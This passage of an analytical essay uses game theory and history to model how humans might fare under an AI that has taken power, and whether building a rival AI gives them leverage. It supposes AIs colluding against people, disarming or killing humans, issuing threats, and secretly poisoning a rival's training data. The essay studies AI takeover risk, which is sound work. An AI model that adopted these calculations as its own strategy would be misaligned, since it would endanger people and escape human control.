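The researchers would run the test with three different AI bidders: a copy of the chooser, another model from the same company, and a model from a different company. If the chooser favoured only copies of itself, humans could avoid the danger by not using a fork. If it favoured any AI over a person, choosing an unrelated model would not help them. The researchers would have to present each offer under both a human and an AI name, in similar prose, and in both orders. Otherwise a preference for machine-written text, or some models' habit of picking whichever option comes first, could be mistaken for loyalty to other AIs.

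People would probably want to negotiate, and the bidding test should let them. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) offers a model. It describes a laboratory experiment in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a GPT-5.2 chatbot or another person, and it compares talking before the game with talking throughout. In the bidding test, the AI should also be able to make the chooser a private offer to cheat the person, and the chooser should have an obvious way to report the offer. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had no such way, or didn't see one, so we can't tell from their silence what they would have done with it.

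The prize would have to matter to the model making the choice. Computing time would not matter to a model with no use for it, so the researchers might first train the model to pursue a harmless goal that needs a lot of it, such as cataloguing every known beetle. They would then have to give the model the computing time it won, because breaking the promise would damage a record of kept promises that humans might later need.

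About 400 runs with each kind of bidder would detect a ten-point difference four times out of five, if the rates were near 50%. That is eight times the sample described in the replication of the shutdown experiment. But many runs of a few models could still give a misleading picture of AIs in general. Żatuchin calculated that testing eight models with 200 trials per pairing would detect a five-point preference for a model's own text slightly more reliably than testing five models with 3,000 trials per pairing.

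The balance of power would be the hardest thing to reproduce. Today the human bidder belongs to the side that owns the data centres, so a chooser that sided with the person might only be siding with the stronger party. In the rival problem, the stronger party is the incumbent. Researchers could imitate this by giving the AI bidder a good chance of winning without the chooser's help, and then raising that chance. If the chooser abandoned the person as the person's odds worsened, it would be acting like the selfish rival in the earlier examples. If it stayed for a smaller share, it would seem at least partially aligned, unless it had recognised the test and was choosing what its makers wanted to see.

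## How humans fare between two powerful AIs

Suppose humans have built a rival AI that has neither joined the incumbent nor defeated it. Each AI controls part of the world, and people live in both parts. Humans might benefit from competition between the AIs, as shoppers usually do when a town has two supermarkets instead of one. But if the AIs fight over territory, humans could be worse off than under a single AI, as people are when two armies fight over their country.

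### Somewhere to flee

Economists have long studied how the strong treat the weak when no court can stop them, as when bandits and kings robbed farmers. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies their reasoning to AIs that care nothing for humans and are too powerful for any government to punish.

In his example, the AIs want zinc, which people mine. Each AI can take anything from the people in its own territory but nothing from those in another AI's. It can seize all the zinc at once, or it can skim, taking little enough that people stay and keep mining. If it seizes everything, some miners leave for another AI's territory and never return, so it collects less in every later year.

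Let S be what the AI gets in the year it seizes everything, T what it gets in a year of skimming, and s what it gets in each year after people have fled. Its patience, δ (delta), is the value it puts on a tonne of zinc next year compared with a tonne now. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI, and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

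The left side is the drop in the AI's takings after people flee, discounted because it comes later. The right side is the zinc the AI gives up this year by skimming. If S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the AI skims when 9δ ≥ 6, so it must value next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. An AI with δ = 0.9 skims, because it gets 40 from skimming and 19 from seizing everything. An AI with δ = 0.5 seizes everything, because that gets it 11 and skimming gets it only 8.

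Thompson expects superintelligent AIs to be patient, because they can back themselves up and have no natural lifespan. He concludes that humans lose everything only if the AI is impatient and they can neither punish it nor leave.

This "market for theft", as he calls it, protects people only if they produce something worth taking, can leave, and have somewhere better to go. By 1961 about three million people had left East Germany for the West, so the East German government built a wall. The other AI also has to take less than the first, perhaps because it has less use for zinc, and the two AIs mustn't collude. When Egypt and the Hittites made peace around 1259 BC, after decades of hostility, each king promised to send back people who fled to his country.

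The rival also matters less to this result than it seems to, because Thompson derives the same inequality for a single AI with no competitors. That AI's victims can't leave, but they have less reason to mine after a robbery, so its takings still fall. A rival helps only if takings fall further when people can leave. Suppose that after a robbery the AI would take 3 a year if the miners were trapped, but only 1 if they could leave. With trapped miners, it would need a δ of at least 6/7, or about 0.86, to choose skimming over robbery. If they could leave, a δ above 0.67 would be enough.

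But a hostile rival also makes the incumbent less patient, because next year's zinc is worth less to an AI that may have lost the mine by then. If the incumbent has a discount factor δ of 0.9 and a 30% chance each year of losing the territory, its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is just below two-thirds, so it strips the territory now. Doing so also keeps the zinc from its rival, just as retreating armies burn crops partly to keep them from the enemy.

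Thompson suggests a strategy for people in disputed territory, where an AI may get only one chance to take anything. The strategy comes from research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce just enough to live on, so robbing them isn't worth the trouble, and offer to produce more for anyone who pays in advance. Suppose the AI would gain 3 at delivery from the trade, or 2 now by ignoring the humans and doing something else. It should pay in advance if it values a gain at delivery at least two-thirds as much as the same gain now.

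An AI that could force people to work would not need to pay them. Thompson also considers slavery, and argues that a patient owner would feed, educate and look after its workers if that raised their output. But Caribbean sugar planters often found it cheaper to work people to death and buy replacements.

### What two bidders would pay

As an AI learns to manage without human labour, that labour gives it less reason to spare people. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) works out how this affects how much competing AIs would offer for human help. He measures an AI's independence from humans by θ (theta), the fraction of its full output that it could produce without them. Today θ is close to zero, since every AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply. An AI with a θ of 1 wouldn't need people.

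Suppose two AIs bid for the help of all humans, who can work with only one of them. The winner produces 100, and the loser produces 90 without human help, so θ = 0.9. If one AI offers humans 4, the other does better by offering 5 than by losing them, so the offers rise until they reach 10. The winner then keeps 90, the same as if it had lost. Competition therefore raises the human share only to 1 − θ, which is 10% here.

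That is still better for people than having one AI. A single AI with all the bargaining power might pay only what keeps people fit for work, perhaps 5%. But if θ rises to 0.95, two competing AIs would pay no more than that. At any higher θ, human help costs more than it adds, so neither AI wants it. When θ reaches 1, no AI would pay anything, however many AIs there are. American farmers and hauliers competed to buy horses, but most of the country's horses and mules disappeared once tractors and lorries could do the work.

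Whether 10% is enough depends on how much people can do with it. Mohseni asks whether people would live as well as they did before AI, when they had all the resources. If AI has made resources ten times as productive, the 10% from the bidding is just enough to give people their old standard of living. If AI has made them only three times as productive, people need a third, and 10% falls far short.

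People may also undercut one another. If the winning AI can get electricians from any of several similar countries, each country has reason to ask for slightly less than the others, until they all get only what they would have had without a deal. Only a group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere escapes this. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls such an input and stays above its old standard of living until the AI is 92% independent. The other 95% need the AI to care about them a great deal long before it reaches that point. The two AIs might not bid against each other at all if they are copies of one model, because they may bargain as a single party.

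A partially aligned rival might give people a share without needing anything in return, but it would then grow more slowly. Suppose both AIs start equal and could double their resources every year by reinvesting everything they produce. The incumbent does so, while the rival gives a tenth of its output to humans and grows by 90% a year. After ten years the incumbent is two-thirds larger than the rival, and after twenty it is almost three times as large. Mohseni proves that if AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, and even one AI with resources cares too little about humans, the human share eventually falls to a level that gives people no more than their old standard of living. A generous rival would therefore not be enough to keep the human share above that level unless something limited the incumbent's growth.

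Mohseni explicitly assumes that AIs become more independent as they become more capable. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing, in which case θ would never reach 1. But an incumbent that expected a long war would want robots that could run its mines and power stations, because human workers can strike or change sides. A rival might therefore make the incumbent independent sooner.

### The cost of a quarrel

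Mohseni identifies a second source of leverage, which is that people may be able to do damage even if their work became worthless. He uses γ (gamma) for the output the AI would lose if bargaining with humans broke down, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources.

If an AI has no need for people (θ = 1) and could produce 100 alone, but humans can destroy 12 of that (γ = 0.12), it is better off with any deal in which it gives up less than 12. If resources are ten times as productive as before AI, people need 10% of them to live as they did then, so they can keep their old standard of living under such a deal only if γ is more than 0.1. Leverage from human work adds to leverage from the threat of destruction. An AI with a θ of 0.95 would give humans up to 5% for their work, and up to 11% in all if they could also destroy 6% of its output.

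Because γ is a fraction of the AI's output, the same damage matters less as the AI grows. If saboteurs can destroy 12 units, they destroy 12% of an output of 100 but only 1.2% of an output of 1,000.

The ability to release a rival would also count towards γ, though Mohseni doesn't discuss it. It might keep its value better than sabotage does, because a rival that captured a fifth of the world would reduce the incumbent's output by a fifth, however rich the incumbent had become. But a richer incumbent would also find it easier to stop the rival.

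Once the rival is loose, humans can't threaten to release it, but they can still help one AI against the other. That help could be worth far more than 1 − θ. In Mohseni's auction, the AI that loses the humans works without them and still produces 90. In a war, it would also face an enemy that humans had made stronger. If that left it with only 60, it would offer up to 40 to have them on its side. So a close war could give people a much larger share than peaceful competition would, but the offers would collapse as soon as one AI won.

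Leverage of this kind also makes an AI hostile to humans. An AI that makes concessions to them only to avoid damage would be better off without humans, and it will look for a way to disarm them so that it can stop making concessions.

### Harm from the fighting

Humans who built a rival would also end whatever peace the incumbent had imposed. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a single dominant power makes conflict less likely, at least once it has become dominant, though he suspects the truth is more complicated. He also warns that the losses from failed bargains may grow enormously as the parties become more capable.

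The AIs might settle their dispute without fighting. Clifton describes two countries that both want a territory and can't divide it. Say it is worth 100 to each, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker. If they trusted a computer simulation of the war, they could let its result decide who got the territory. That would be worth 60 to the stronger and 40 to the weaker, and nobody would have to die. But each side has reason to hide its true strength, and the loser has reason to ignore the result. Even if the AIs kept their word, the people living in the territory would have no say in which of them took it.

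If the AIs fight, people could suffer without being targets. In the Thirty Years' War, Swedish and French armies fought the Habsburgs largely on German soil, and the German lands lost perhaps a fifth or more of their population. Most of the victims died of hunger and disease.

The fighting would also use up resources that people need. In a simple model by the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal opponents then each spend a quarter of what the prize is worth to them, so together they use up half its value. During the First World War, Germany diverted scarce nitrogen from fertiliser to explosives, and harvests fell. An AI could starve people without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land and electricity, and it would bid higher if it had an enemy to arm against.

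*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on how language models behave toward one another. In the first, groups of models shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. A model that takes more gains for a while, but if they all do it, the resource collapses. Even the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource going only 54% of the time. In the second, models ran eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts to some degree, even from a neutral start. Both experiments date from 2024, so later models may do better. Hammond and colleagues also point out that AIs could be better than people at avoiding needless escalation, because they can take in more information and weigh more possible outcomes.

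An AI that was short of robots might get people to do its fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided open war with each other but backed opposite sides in Korea, where more than two million people died. The great powers also largely decided when that war ended. South Korea's president wanted to fight on and refused to sign the armistice of 1953, but it took effect anyway.

People could also become hostages. Suppose the rival is partially aligned and would give up 10% of its resources to save a certain city. The incumbent can then threaten to destroy the city unless the rival hands over 8%. This threat works only because the rival cares about people, so the kind of rival humans would most want also gives the incumbent a reason to threaten them.

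The rival could try to prevent such threats by committing never to give in, but the incumbent might already have committed to carrying them out. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window first, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash. Similarly, if both AIs commit themselves, the incumbent carries out its threat, and humans could be harmed.

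Clifton works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies the worst outcomes AI might cause. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, explains that the group is mainly concerned about AIs deliberately creating suffering during conflicts with each other. An AI might do this to pressure an enemy that cared about the victims. For the people involved, this could be worse than extinction, so it would need a negative number on the 0-to-100 scale used earlier for G, the value of building.

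In the first example, G was 19, and 3 points of that came from a 30% chance that the rival would pursue its own ends, an outcome worth 10. If a tenth of those cases turn into a war of threats worth −100, G falls to 15.7. If such a war is worth −1,000, G falls to −11.3, and humans would do better to accept extinction than to build the rival. Nobody knows how likely such a war is or what value to give it, but even a 3% chance of one can determine whether humans should build the rival.

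One idea for reducing this danger is to give an AI what Clifton calls a surrogate goal. The AI would care about something harmless, such as keeping a worthless crystal intact, as much as it cared about people. Anyone who wanted to threaten the AI could then threaten the crystal instead, and no one would suffer if they carried out the threat. Related ideas now make up one of the group's two main research programmes. But according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, AIs won't necessarily adopt such arrangements, even when every party would gain. Humans would also struggle to give the rival this goal if they couldn't reliably give it any goal.

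### A weak ally after victory

Suppose humans pick the right side and the rival AI wins. Niccolò Machiavelli warned rulers about a similar situation in chapter 13 of *The Prince* (c. 1513). He called troops borrowed from a powerful neighbour auxiliaries, and thought them more dangerous than mercenaries because they arrive united and already obey someone else. A ruler who relied on them, he argued, would be defeated if they lost and become their prisoner if they won. One of his examples is a Byzantine emperor who brought ten thousand Turks into Greece to fight his rivals, only for the Turks to refuse to leave when the war ended.

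Machiavelli also describes how Pope Julius II borrowed Spanish troops and escaped the danger by luck. The French beat those troops at Ravenna in 1512, but a Swiss army then unexpectedly drove the French out, leaving Julius at the mercy of neither his enemies nor his allies. Humans between two AIs could hope for similar luck if the AIs exhausted each other, but there would be no third force to step in unless humans had kept one of their own.

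The Tlaxcalans of central Mexico are a fuller example of what can happen to the weaker partner. In 1519 Tlaxcala was a small independent state surrounded by the Aztec empire, which had cut off its supplies of salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought Hernán Cortés when he arrived, then joined him against the Aztecs. At first they were the stronger partner. When Cortés fled the Aztec capital in 1520 with hundreds of his men dead, the Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed the rest of his force, but they took him in. They then supplied thousands of soldiers for the siege that destroyed the city in 1521. Cortés hanged one of their commanders that year for leaving the army. Spaniards kept arriving, and the Tlaxcalans were never the stronger partner again.

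The Tlaxcalans did get something for their help. The Spanish crown ruled them directly instead of handing them over to individual colonists who would live off their labour, as it did with many of their neighbours. They kept much of their land and governed themselves through their own council. Some of their nobles won the right to ride horses and carry Spanish weapons, which the law denied to most indigenous people. In 1535 the crown gave the city of Tlaxcala a coat of arms.

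But the Tlaxcalans had become Spanish subjects. They later claimed that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute, but the crown collected maize from them every year. Colonial officials made them work on the new Spanish city of Puebla. Friars suppressed their religion, and the authorities executed several nobles for practising it. Despite the alliance, epidemics that began with the Spaniards' arrival killed most of the Tlaxcalans within a century.

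The Tlaxcalans fared better than most of the peoples around them, but worse than they had hoped. They also gave up their independence. Humans under an incumbent AI would already have lost theirs, so they would risk less by joining a stronger ally.

Spain had practical reasons for honouring part of the bargain. It needed Tlaxcalan soldiers for later conquests, and in 1591, seventy years after the siege, it still needed Tlaxcalans to settle its dangerous northern frontier. About 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to go in return for land, freedom from tribute and the right to carry arms. A rival AI with enough robots would not need to make humans such an offer.

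## When the threat to build a rival carries force

Humans might get some of the benefit of a rival AI without building one. The possibility of one may be enough to persuade the incumbent to leave people their farmland and electricity.

### Build or refrain

A small game with invented numbers shows when humans would carry out a threat to build a rival. The incumbent moves first and treats humans well or badly. Humans then decide whether to build the rival. Outcomes for humans run from 0 (extinction) to 1 (a full recovery). Without a rival, bad treatment leaves them at 0.1 (perhaps a few million people on poor land) and good treatment leaves them at 0.3.

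If humans build, the outcome depends on what the rival does. The table gives two sets of odds, one hopeful and one grim.

| What the rival does | Outcome for humans | Hopeful odds | Grim odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps humans | 0.9 | 20% | 2% |
| Joins the incumbent | 0.05 | 40% | 60% |
| Goes its own way | 0.1 | 40% | 38% |

With the hopeful odds, the value of building is

G = (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.24.

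If building a rival is worth 0.24 to humans, badly treated humans will build one, because they get only 0.1 otherwise. Their threat is therefore credible. Well-treated humans would rather keep their 0.3. With the grim odds, G, the value of building, is only about 0.09. Even badly treated humans then do better by not building, so the threat is not credible and the incumbent can ignore it.

Building a rival can be worthwhile for humans even if it is unlikely to help them. Suppose a rival that doesn't help is equally likely to join the incumbent or go its own way. Bad treatment leaves humans at 0.1, so building is better for them if the chance of help is above about 3%. If bad treatment left them at 0.2 instead, they would need a chance of about 15%. The incumbent therefore has more reason to believe the threat when it treats people worse.

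This also limits what the threat can achieve. With the hopeful odds, the incumbent only has to raise humans from 0.1 to slightly more than 0.24, and a selfish incumbent would stop there. If only a few thousand engineers could build a rival, the incumbent could keep them in comfort and leave everyone else at 0.1. But it would have to satisfy every group with enough chips, because one desperate laboratory could launch a rival alone.

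### Twenty towns and a price war

Under the grim odds, humans are like a company that threatens a price war that would hurt its own profits. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) restates a well-known puzzle about such threats, which the game theorist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. The chain earns 5 in a town where no competitor opens, 2 if it shares the market peacefully, and 0 if it starts a price war. A competitor earns 2 from sharing the market, 0 from a price war, and 1 if it invests its money elsewhere instead.

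The chain would like to scare competitors away by threatening to fight them all. But in the last town it has nobody left to scare, so it will share the market and earn its 2. The twentieth competitor knows this and opens a shop. As in the truce game with a known last round, the same reasoning then applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so all 20 competitors open shops and the chain earns 40.

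Selten called this a paradox because the reasoning seems sound, but few people would expect a real chain to behave that way. Trockel points out that if the chain fought the first seven competitors and this scared off the next nine, it would earn 45 from those nine towns alone.

Two pairs of economists, David Kreps with Robert Wilson and Paul Milgrom with John Roberts, explained in 1982 that the threat could work if competitors had even a slight suspicion that the chain enjoys price wars or doesn't know how to do anything else. Each fight strengthens the suspicion, so even an ordinary chain gains by fighting early, and nearly all the competitors stay away. The threat fails only near the end of the series, when the chain has few towns left to protect.

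Humans threatening to build a rival are like the chain in its twentieth and last town. They can't build a reputation by releasing several rivals, so the incumbent has to judge whether they would gain by releasing one. The chain gives way in the twentieth town because sharing the market still earns it 2. If sharing would bankrupt it, the chain would have little to lose from a price war, and the last competitor should be afraid to enter. Humans at 0.1 with a G of 0.24 also have little to lose by releasing a rival.

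Trockel suggests that the chain could also make its threat work by settling its response before it knows whether a competitor will open. A competitor who expects a fight then has good reason to stay away, even if everyone knows the chain would prefer to share the market. Humans could try something similar by giving the crew of a hidden data centre sealed orders to launch the rival if the incumbent cuts off their city's food. But the crew would still have to decide whether to obey once the food was cut off.

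### What the incumbent stands to lose

A rival can be very costly to the incumbent without doing humans any good. Suppose the incumbent loses 0.8 of what it holds if the rival helps humans and 0.5 if the rival goes its own way. If the rival joins it, it still loses 0.3, because its new partner wants a share. With the hopeful odds, its expected loss is

(0.2 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48.

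Under the grim odds, building a rival is worth almost two-thirds less to humans than under the hopeful odds, but the incumbent's expected loss falls by only a fifth, to about 0.39. The incumbent would therefore give up a lot to avoid a rival that humans don't want to build.

An empty threat can still work if the incumbent isn't sure it is empty. Suppose the incumbent loses 0.05 by treating humans well. With the grim odds, it should still do so if it thinks there is more than a 13% chance that they would build a rival anyway, since 13% of the 0.39 it would lose if they did is about 0.05. Humans might build one because they misjudge the odds or prefer revenge to life on a reservation. Nuclear powers have relied on the same principle, making threats that create a risk of disaster rather than a certainty.

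The incumbent can reduce its loss by offering a rival part of what it holds in return for not opposing it. Suppose it offers any rival a 0.35 share, and every rival accepts. Its loss under the hopeful odds falls from 0.48 to 0.35. More importantly, humans now get only 0.05 by building a rival, so they won't build one however badly the incumbent treats them, and the incumbent never has to give up the 0.35.

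But some rivals may refuse the offer or distrust it. If the incumbent wins over half of those that would otherwise have helped humans or gone their own way, G is still about 0.15, and badly treated humans would still build a rival. The incumbent would have to win over about three-quarters of them to make the threat empty. If humans can stop the two AIs from negotiating, they keep the threat credible and also protect themselves.

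Threats may also be pointless if an AI doesn't respond to them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour, and that a powerful AI outside human control is unlikely to do this. Once it can copy itself and secure its own chips and energy, it may be able to ignore sanctions, lawsuits and even military force. This is a good reason to doubt that humans could deter the incumbent by bombing one of its data centres, but a weaker reason to doubt that a rival would deter it. A rival would compete for the same chips and energy, and an AI that had planned and won a takeover could presumably take that into account.

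### Conceding or disarming

Besides treating humans well or badly, the incumbent can destroy their means of building a rival. It will never give them more than it would lose by disarming them. Suppose treating them well means giving up 0.05 of what it holds. If disarming them would use up 0.1, the incumbent loses less by treating them well. If disarming them would use up only 0.02, it disarms them and can then treat them as badly as it likes.

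Humans can make disarmament more expensive by making it unreliable. Suppose the incumbent can raid every data centre it knows about for 0.02, but there is a 10% chance that it misses one and the people there launch a rival. With the hopeful odds, the raid then costs it

0.02 + (0.1 × 0.48) = 0.068,

which is more than the 0.05 it would spend on good treatment. The raid is the cheaper choice only if the chance of missing a site is below about 6%. A few hidden machines may therefore protect humans better than a large data centre that everyone can see.

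An open threat might provoke a search for those machines. But keeping quiet wouldn't make humans safe, because the incumbent can work out what people with chips can build.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that the easiest way to disarm humans is to kill them. Humans alone might have no chance against a superintelligence, but another superintelligence they built might. An AI that left people alive would have to detect every secret project in the world while clever people tried to evade its surveillance. He adds that an AI might kill people for this reason even before it could replace them with something more useful.

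Christiano partly agrees. In his reply under the post, he says killing most humans might be the easiest way to win a conflict, especially for a weak AI, which may have no other way to be sure they aren't a threat. But he thinks a very powerful AI would save almost no resources by killing them. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter argued that running several superintelligent police for every human would take little energy compared with keeping that human alive. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than 99%.

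Part of the disagreement is about how long a weak AI would stay weak. Soares thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano thinks it could, so he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources.

Whether people live or die may depend on which view is right, but on either view they have little bargaining power over a very powerful incumbent. If killing them takes the fewest resources, it kills them. If surveillance takes almost none, it can let them live under guard, and it has no reason to concede more than the resources it would spend on watching them. The threat has most force against a weaker incumbent that can't watch everyone and still needs people alive, perhaps to run its power stations. But if its robots took over that work before its surveillance improved, it would be the kind of AI that Christiano thinks is most likely to kill.

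### When each side expects the other to strike

How much would an AI pay to be rid of a threat from humans? Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, answers this for a simpler case with a single AI that humans may switch off. The AI earns 1 in every period it runs, and humans shut it down with probability p in each period. It can instead fight them at a one-time cost. It always wins, and nobody can shut it down afterwards. With δ again standing for the AI's patience, fighting pays when the cost is below

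δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

The left-hand term is what the AI earns after winning, and the right-hand term is what it expects to earn if it never fights. An AI with a δ of 0.99 that faces a 1% risk of shutdown in each period will fight if the cost is less than 48.75 periods of income. With a δ of 0.9 and a 10% risk, it will fight only if the cost is less than 3.7 periods. An AI with a δ of 0.5 won't fight even if the risk is 50% and the cost is zero, because fighting would still lose it a period's income and it cares too little about the future.

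Saklakov's formula can be adapted to the rival. Suppose the incumbent has a δ of 0.99, and a rival would take 48% of its income from then on instead of all of it. Disarming humans is then worth up to about 23 periods of income if there is a 1% chance in each period that they launch a rival, but only about 3 if the chance is 0.1%. Humans therefore want a launch to be very likely if the incumbent mistreats them and very unlikely otherwise. A rival that an engineer could start by mistake, or that an angry faction could seize, would make the incumbent keener to disarm everyone.

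Saklakov also describes the contest as a game in which humans either trust the AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Mutual trust and mutual attack can both be equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing course alone. Mutual trust is an equilibrium only if the AI would do worse by fighting humans who trust it than by cooperating. Otherwise, humans who know this should try to shut it down first, and an AI that expects them to do so might as well fight. Saklakov gives no figures for most of the payoffs and assumes that an AI that attacks trusting humans always succeeds, so the result can't show how likely either outcome is.

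The same two outcomes are possible when humans can build a rival. Suppose the incumbent gives up 0.05 to treat humans well and would give up 0.1 to disarm them. If it leaves them alone and they don't build, they have 0.3, and both sides are better off than if they fought. But if it disarms them first, they end up with 0. Humans who suspect that it is about to disarm them should therefore build while they still can. With the hopeful odds, a 20% chance of being disarmed is enough to justify building, because waiting gives them only an 80% chance of 0.3, which is worth 0.24.

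The incumbent AI also has to worry about humans. If it thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that they will build a rival even if it treats them well, it is better off disarming them. Each side's suspicion then gives the other more reason to be suspicious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a similar security dilemma, in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects humans to try to shut it down.

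Saklakov leaves contests between humans and several AIs to future work, but conjectures that peace would probably require that every advanced AI be worse off if it seized power. A rival that humans can't align might well benefit from seizing power. So an incumbent AI that was otherwise content to live beside humans might refuse to if they could release such a rival.

### What each side knows about the rival

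Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard theory of war to explain why the incumbent and humans might fight even when a deal would leave both better off. Suppose two sides are fighting over everything they own, each has an even chance of winning, and the war would destroy 20% of it. Each side can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original total from war, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them between 40% and 60%. But if each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and no split can give them both that much.

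Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree often about their chances of winning a war against each other. Nobody can convert an AI's test scores into its odds of winning, and no such war has ever been fought. The two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who think of AIs as obedient tools, for example, may assume that humans are certain to win. Both sides also have reason to bluff, and a bluff is harder to expose when nobody knows how strong the AI is.

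With a rival, humans and the incumbent AI also have to predict what a third party would do, and each side may have information the other lacks. Humans know how they trained the rival, how it did in their tests and where they have hidden it. The incumbent knows what it would offer the rival and whether it has tampered with the rival's training.

Suppose the incumbent has secretly poisoned the training data, so the grim odds are the true ones, but humans still believe the hopeful odds. If the incumbent wrongly assumes that they have found out, it expects them not to build the rival, so it treats them badly. They build it, and on average they end up with 0.09 instead of the 0.3 that good treatment would have given them, while the incumbent loses 0.39 to save 0.05. The incumbent could have warned them, but they would have had no reason to believe it, because it would have given the same warning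 if the data had been clean. It could have proved its claim by showing them the altered files, but then they would have deleted the files and trained the rival again.

Good news about the rival can be just as hard for humans to share. Suppose their tests convince them that the rival is 60% likely to help and 20% likely to do each of the other two things. G rises to 0.57, so they should reject any offer below that. To convince the incumbent, they would have to show it the tests or the rival, and the incumbent might then find a weakness or work out where the data centre is. If they say nothing, the incumbent may think 0.3 is a generous offer and be surprised when they build.

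Goldstein limits his argument to AIs about as powerful as humans. He thinks it wouldn't apply to a far stronger AI, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. But an incumbent AI that much stronger than humans might still have reason to bargain with them if they could release a rival nearly as strong as it is.

### Deals that change the balance of power

Even if both sides agree about the rival, they may not be able to rely on a deal. Goldstein's second explanation for war is a shift in power. A side that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight now, because its opponent will demand better terms later. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. A half-built rival would be a similar target, since the incumbent could destroy it more easily before humans switched it on.

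Sudden shifts in power are especially dangerous. Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that when power changes gradually, the two sides may be able to keep the peace by adjusting the terms as they go. But if humans switched on a finished rival AI, the balance of power could change within hours.

Humans may also be losing power while they negotiate. The incumbent is probably building more robots and improving its surveillance, which would make a rival easier to defeat. The damage humans can do by other means, Mohseni's γ, shrinks as a share of the incumbent's output. Suppose G is 0.24 this year and will be 0.12 next year. The incumbent offers 0.3 now, but next year it will only have to offer slightly more than 0.12. If humans care mainly about later years, they should build now, even though they would have accepted a permanent 0.3.

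The incumbent might offer humans 0.3 permanently if they gave up their chips. But once they had done so, they could no longer build a rival, and the incumbent could go back to treating them badly. If they kept the chips, the incumbent would remain in danger. Goldstein describes the same difficulty with the Golan Heights in 1967. Whoever held the high ground would have a decisive advantage in any later fight, so neither side could safely let the other have it. He expects humans and AIs to have similar trouble agreeing on an off-switch, because an AI that accepts one becomes less powerful. Giving up only half the chips doesn't remove the problem, because it makes the other half easier to take.

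If they do fight, they might still agree on limits. For instance, the incumbent could destroy data centres but leave cities alone. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks its enemy is more than 50% likely to do the same.

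Countries at war have often limited the fighting by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and ordinary weapons. They have also spared each other's civilians partly to protect their own. But an AI may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return. Goldstein revives an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that countries publish price lists for the damage they did to each other. Humans could announce that they would destroy one of the incumbent's data centres for every city it destroyed. They couldn't list the release of a rival AI as a response, because they have no way to release a small part of one or to call it back once it has done equivalent damage.

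## When fear of the rival keeps humans to a promise not to build

If humans and the incumbent want to avoid a war, they need a deal that both will keep. The obvious one is a treaty in which the incumbent treats humans well and humans promise not to build a rival. The incumbent couldn't search everywhere humans might hide chips, but fear of the rival might be enough to make humans keep their promise.

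### Agreements without an enforcer

The economist Telser (1980) argues in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* that when no outsider enforces a deal, each party stops cooperating if it would gain more by stopping now than it expects to gain by continuing. Salib and Goldstein's AI applies the same test when it weighs one attack against years of trade. In a later chapter of the same title, Telser (1987) adds that each party judges for itself whether the other has cheated, and can respond only by ending the deal.

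Suppose the incumbent offers humans a treaty that gives them good farmland, hospitals and their own power stations, worth 0.5 on the scale from 0 (extinction) to 1 (full recovery). With the hopeful odds used earlier, building a rival is worth 0.24 to them. They would lose 0.26 by breaking their promise not to build one, so they would keep it even if the incumbent never checked.

The incumbent also has reason to keep its side. If it loses 0.05 of what it holds by raising humans from 0.1 to 0.3, as before, then at the same rate it loses 0.1 by raising them to 0.5. If it breaks the treaty and humans fall back to 0.1, they will build a rival, and the incumbent would lose 0.48. G, the value of building, is again between what humans get without a deal (0.1) and what the treaty gives them (0.5), so both the threat and the promise are credible.

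That protection fails if the incumbent destroys humans' chips first. Suppose a surprise raid lowers the incumbent's payoff by 0.02, as before, but has a 20% chance of missing a site that then launches a rival. The expected loss is 0.02 + (0.2 × 0.48) = 0.116, slightly more than the incumbent loses under the treaty, so it leaves humans alone. A generous treaty also gives humans less reason to build first. When good treatment was worth only 0.3, a 20% chance of being disarmed was enough to make them do so. When it is worth 0.5, they should wait unless that chance is above 52%.

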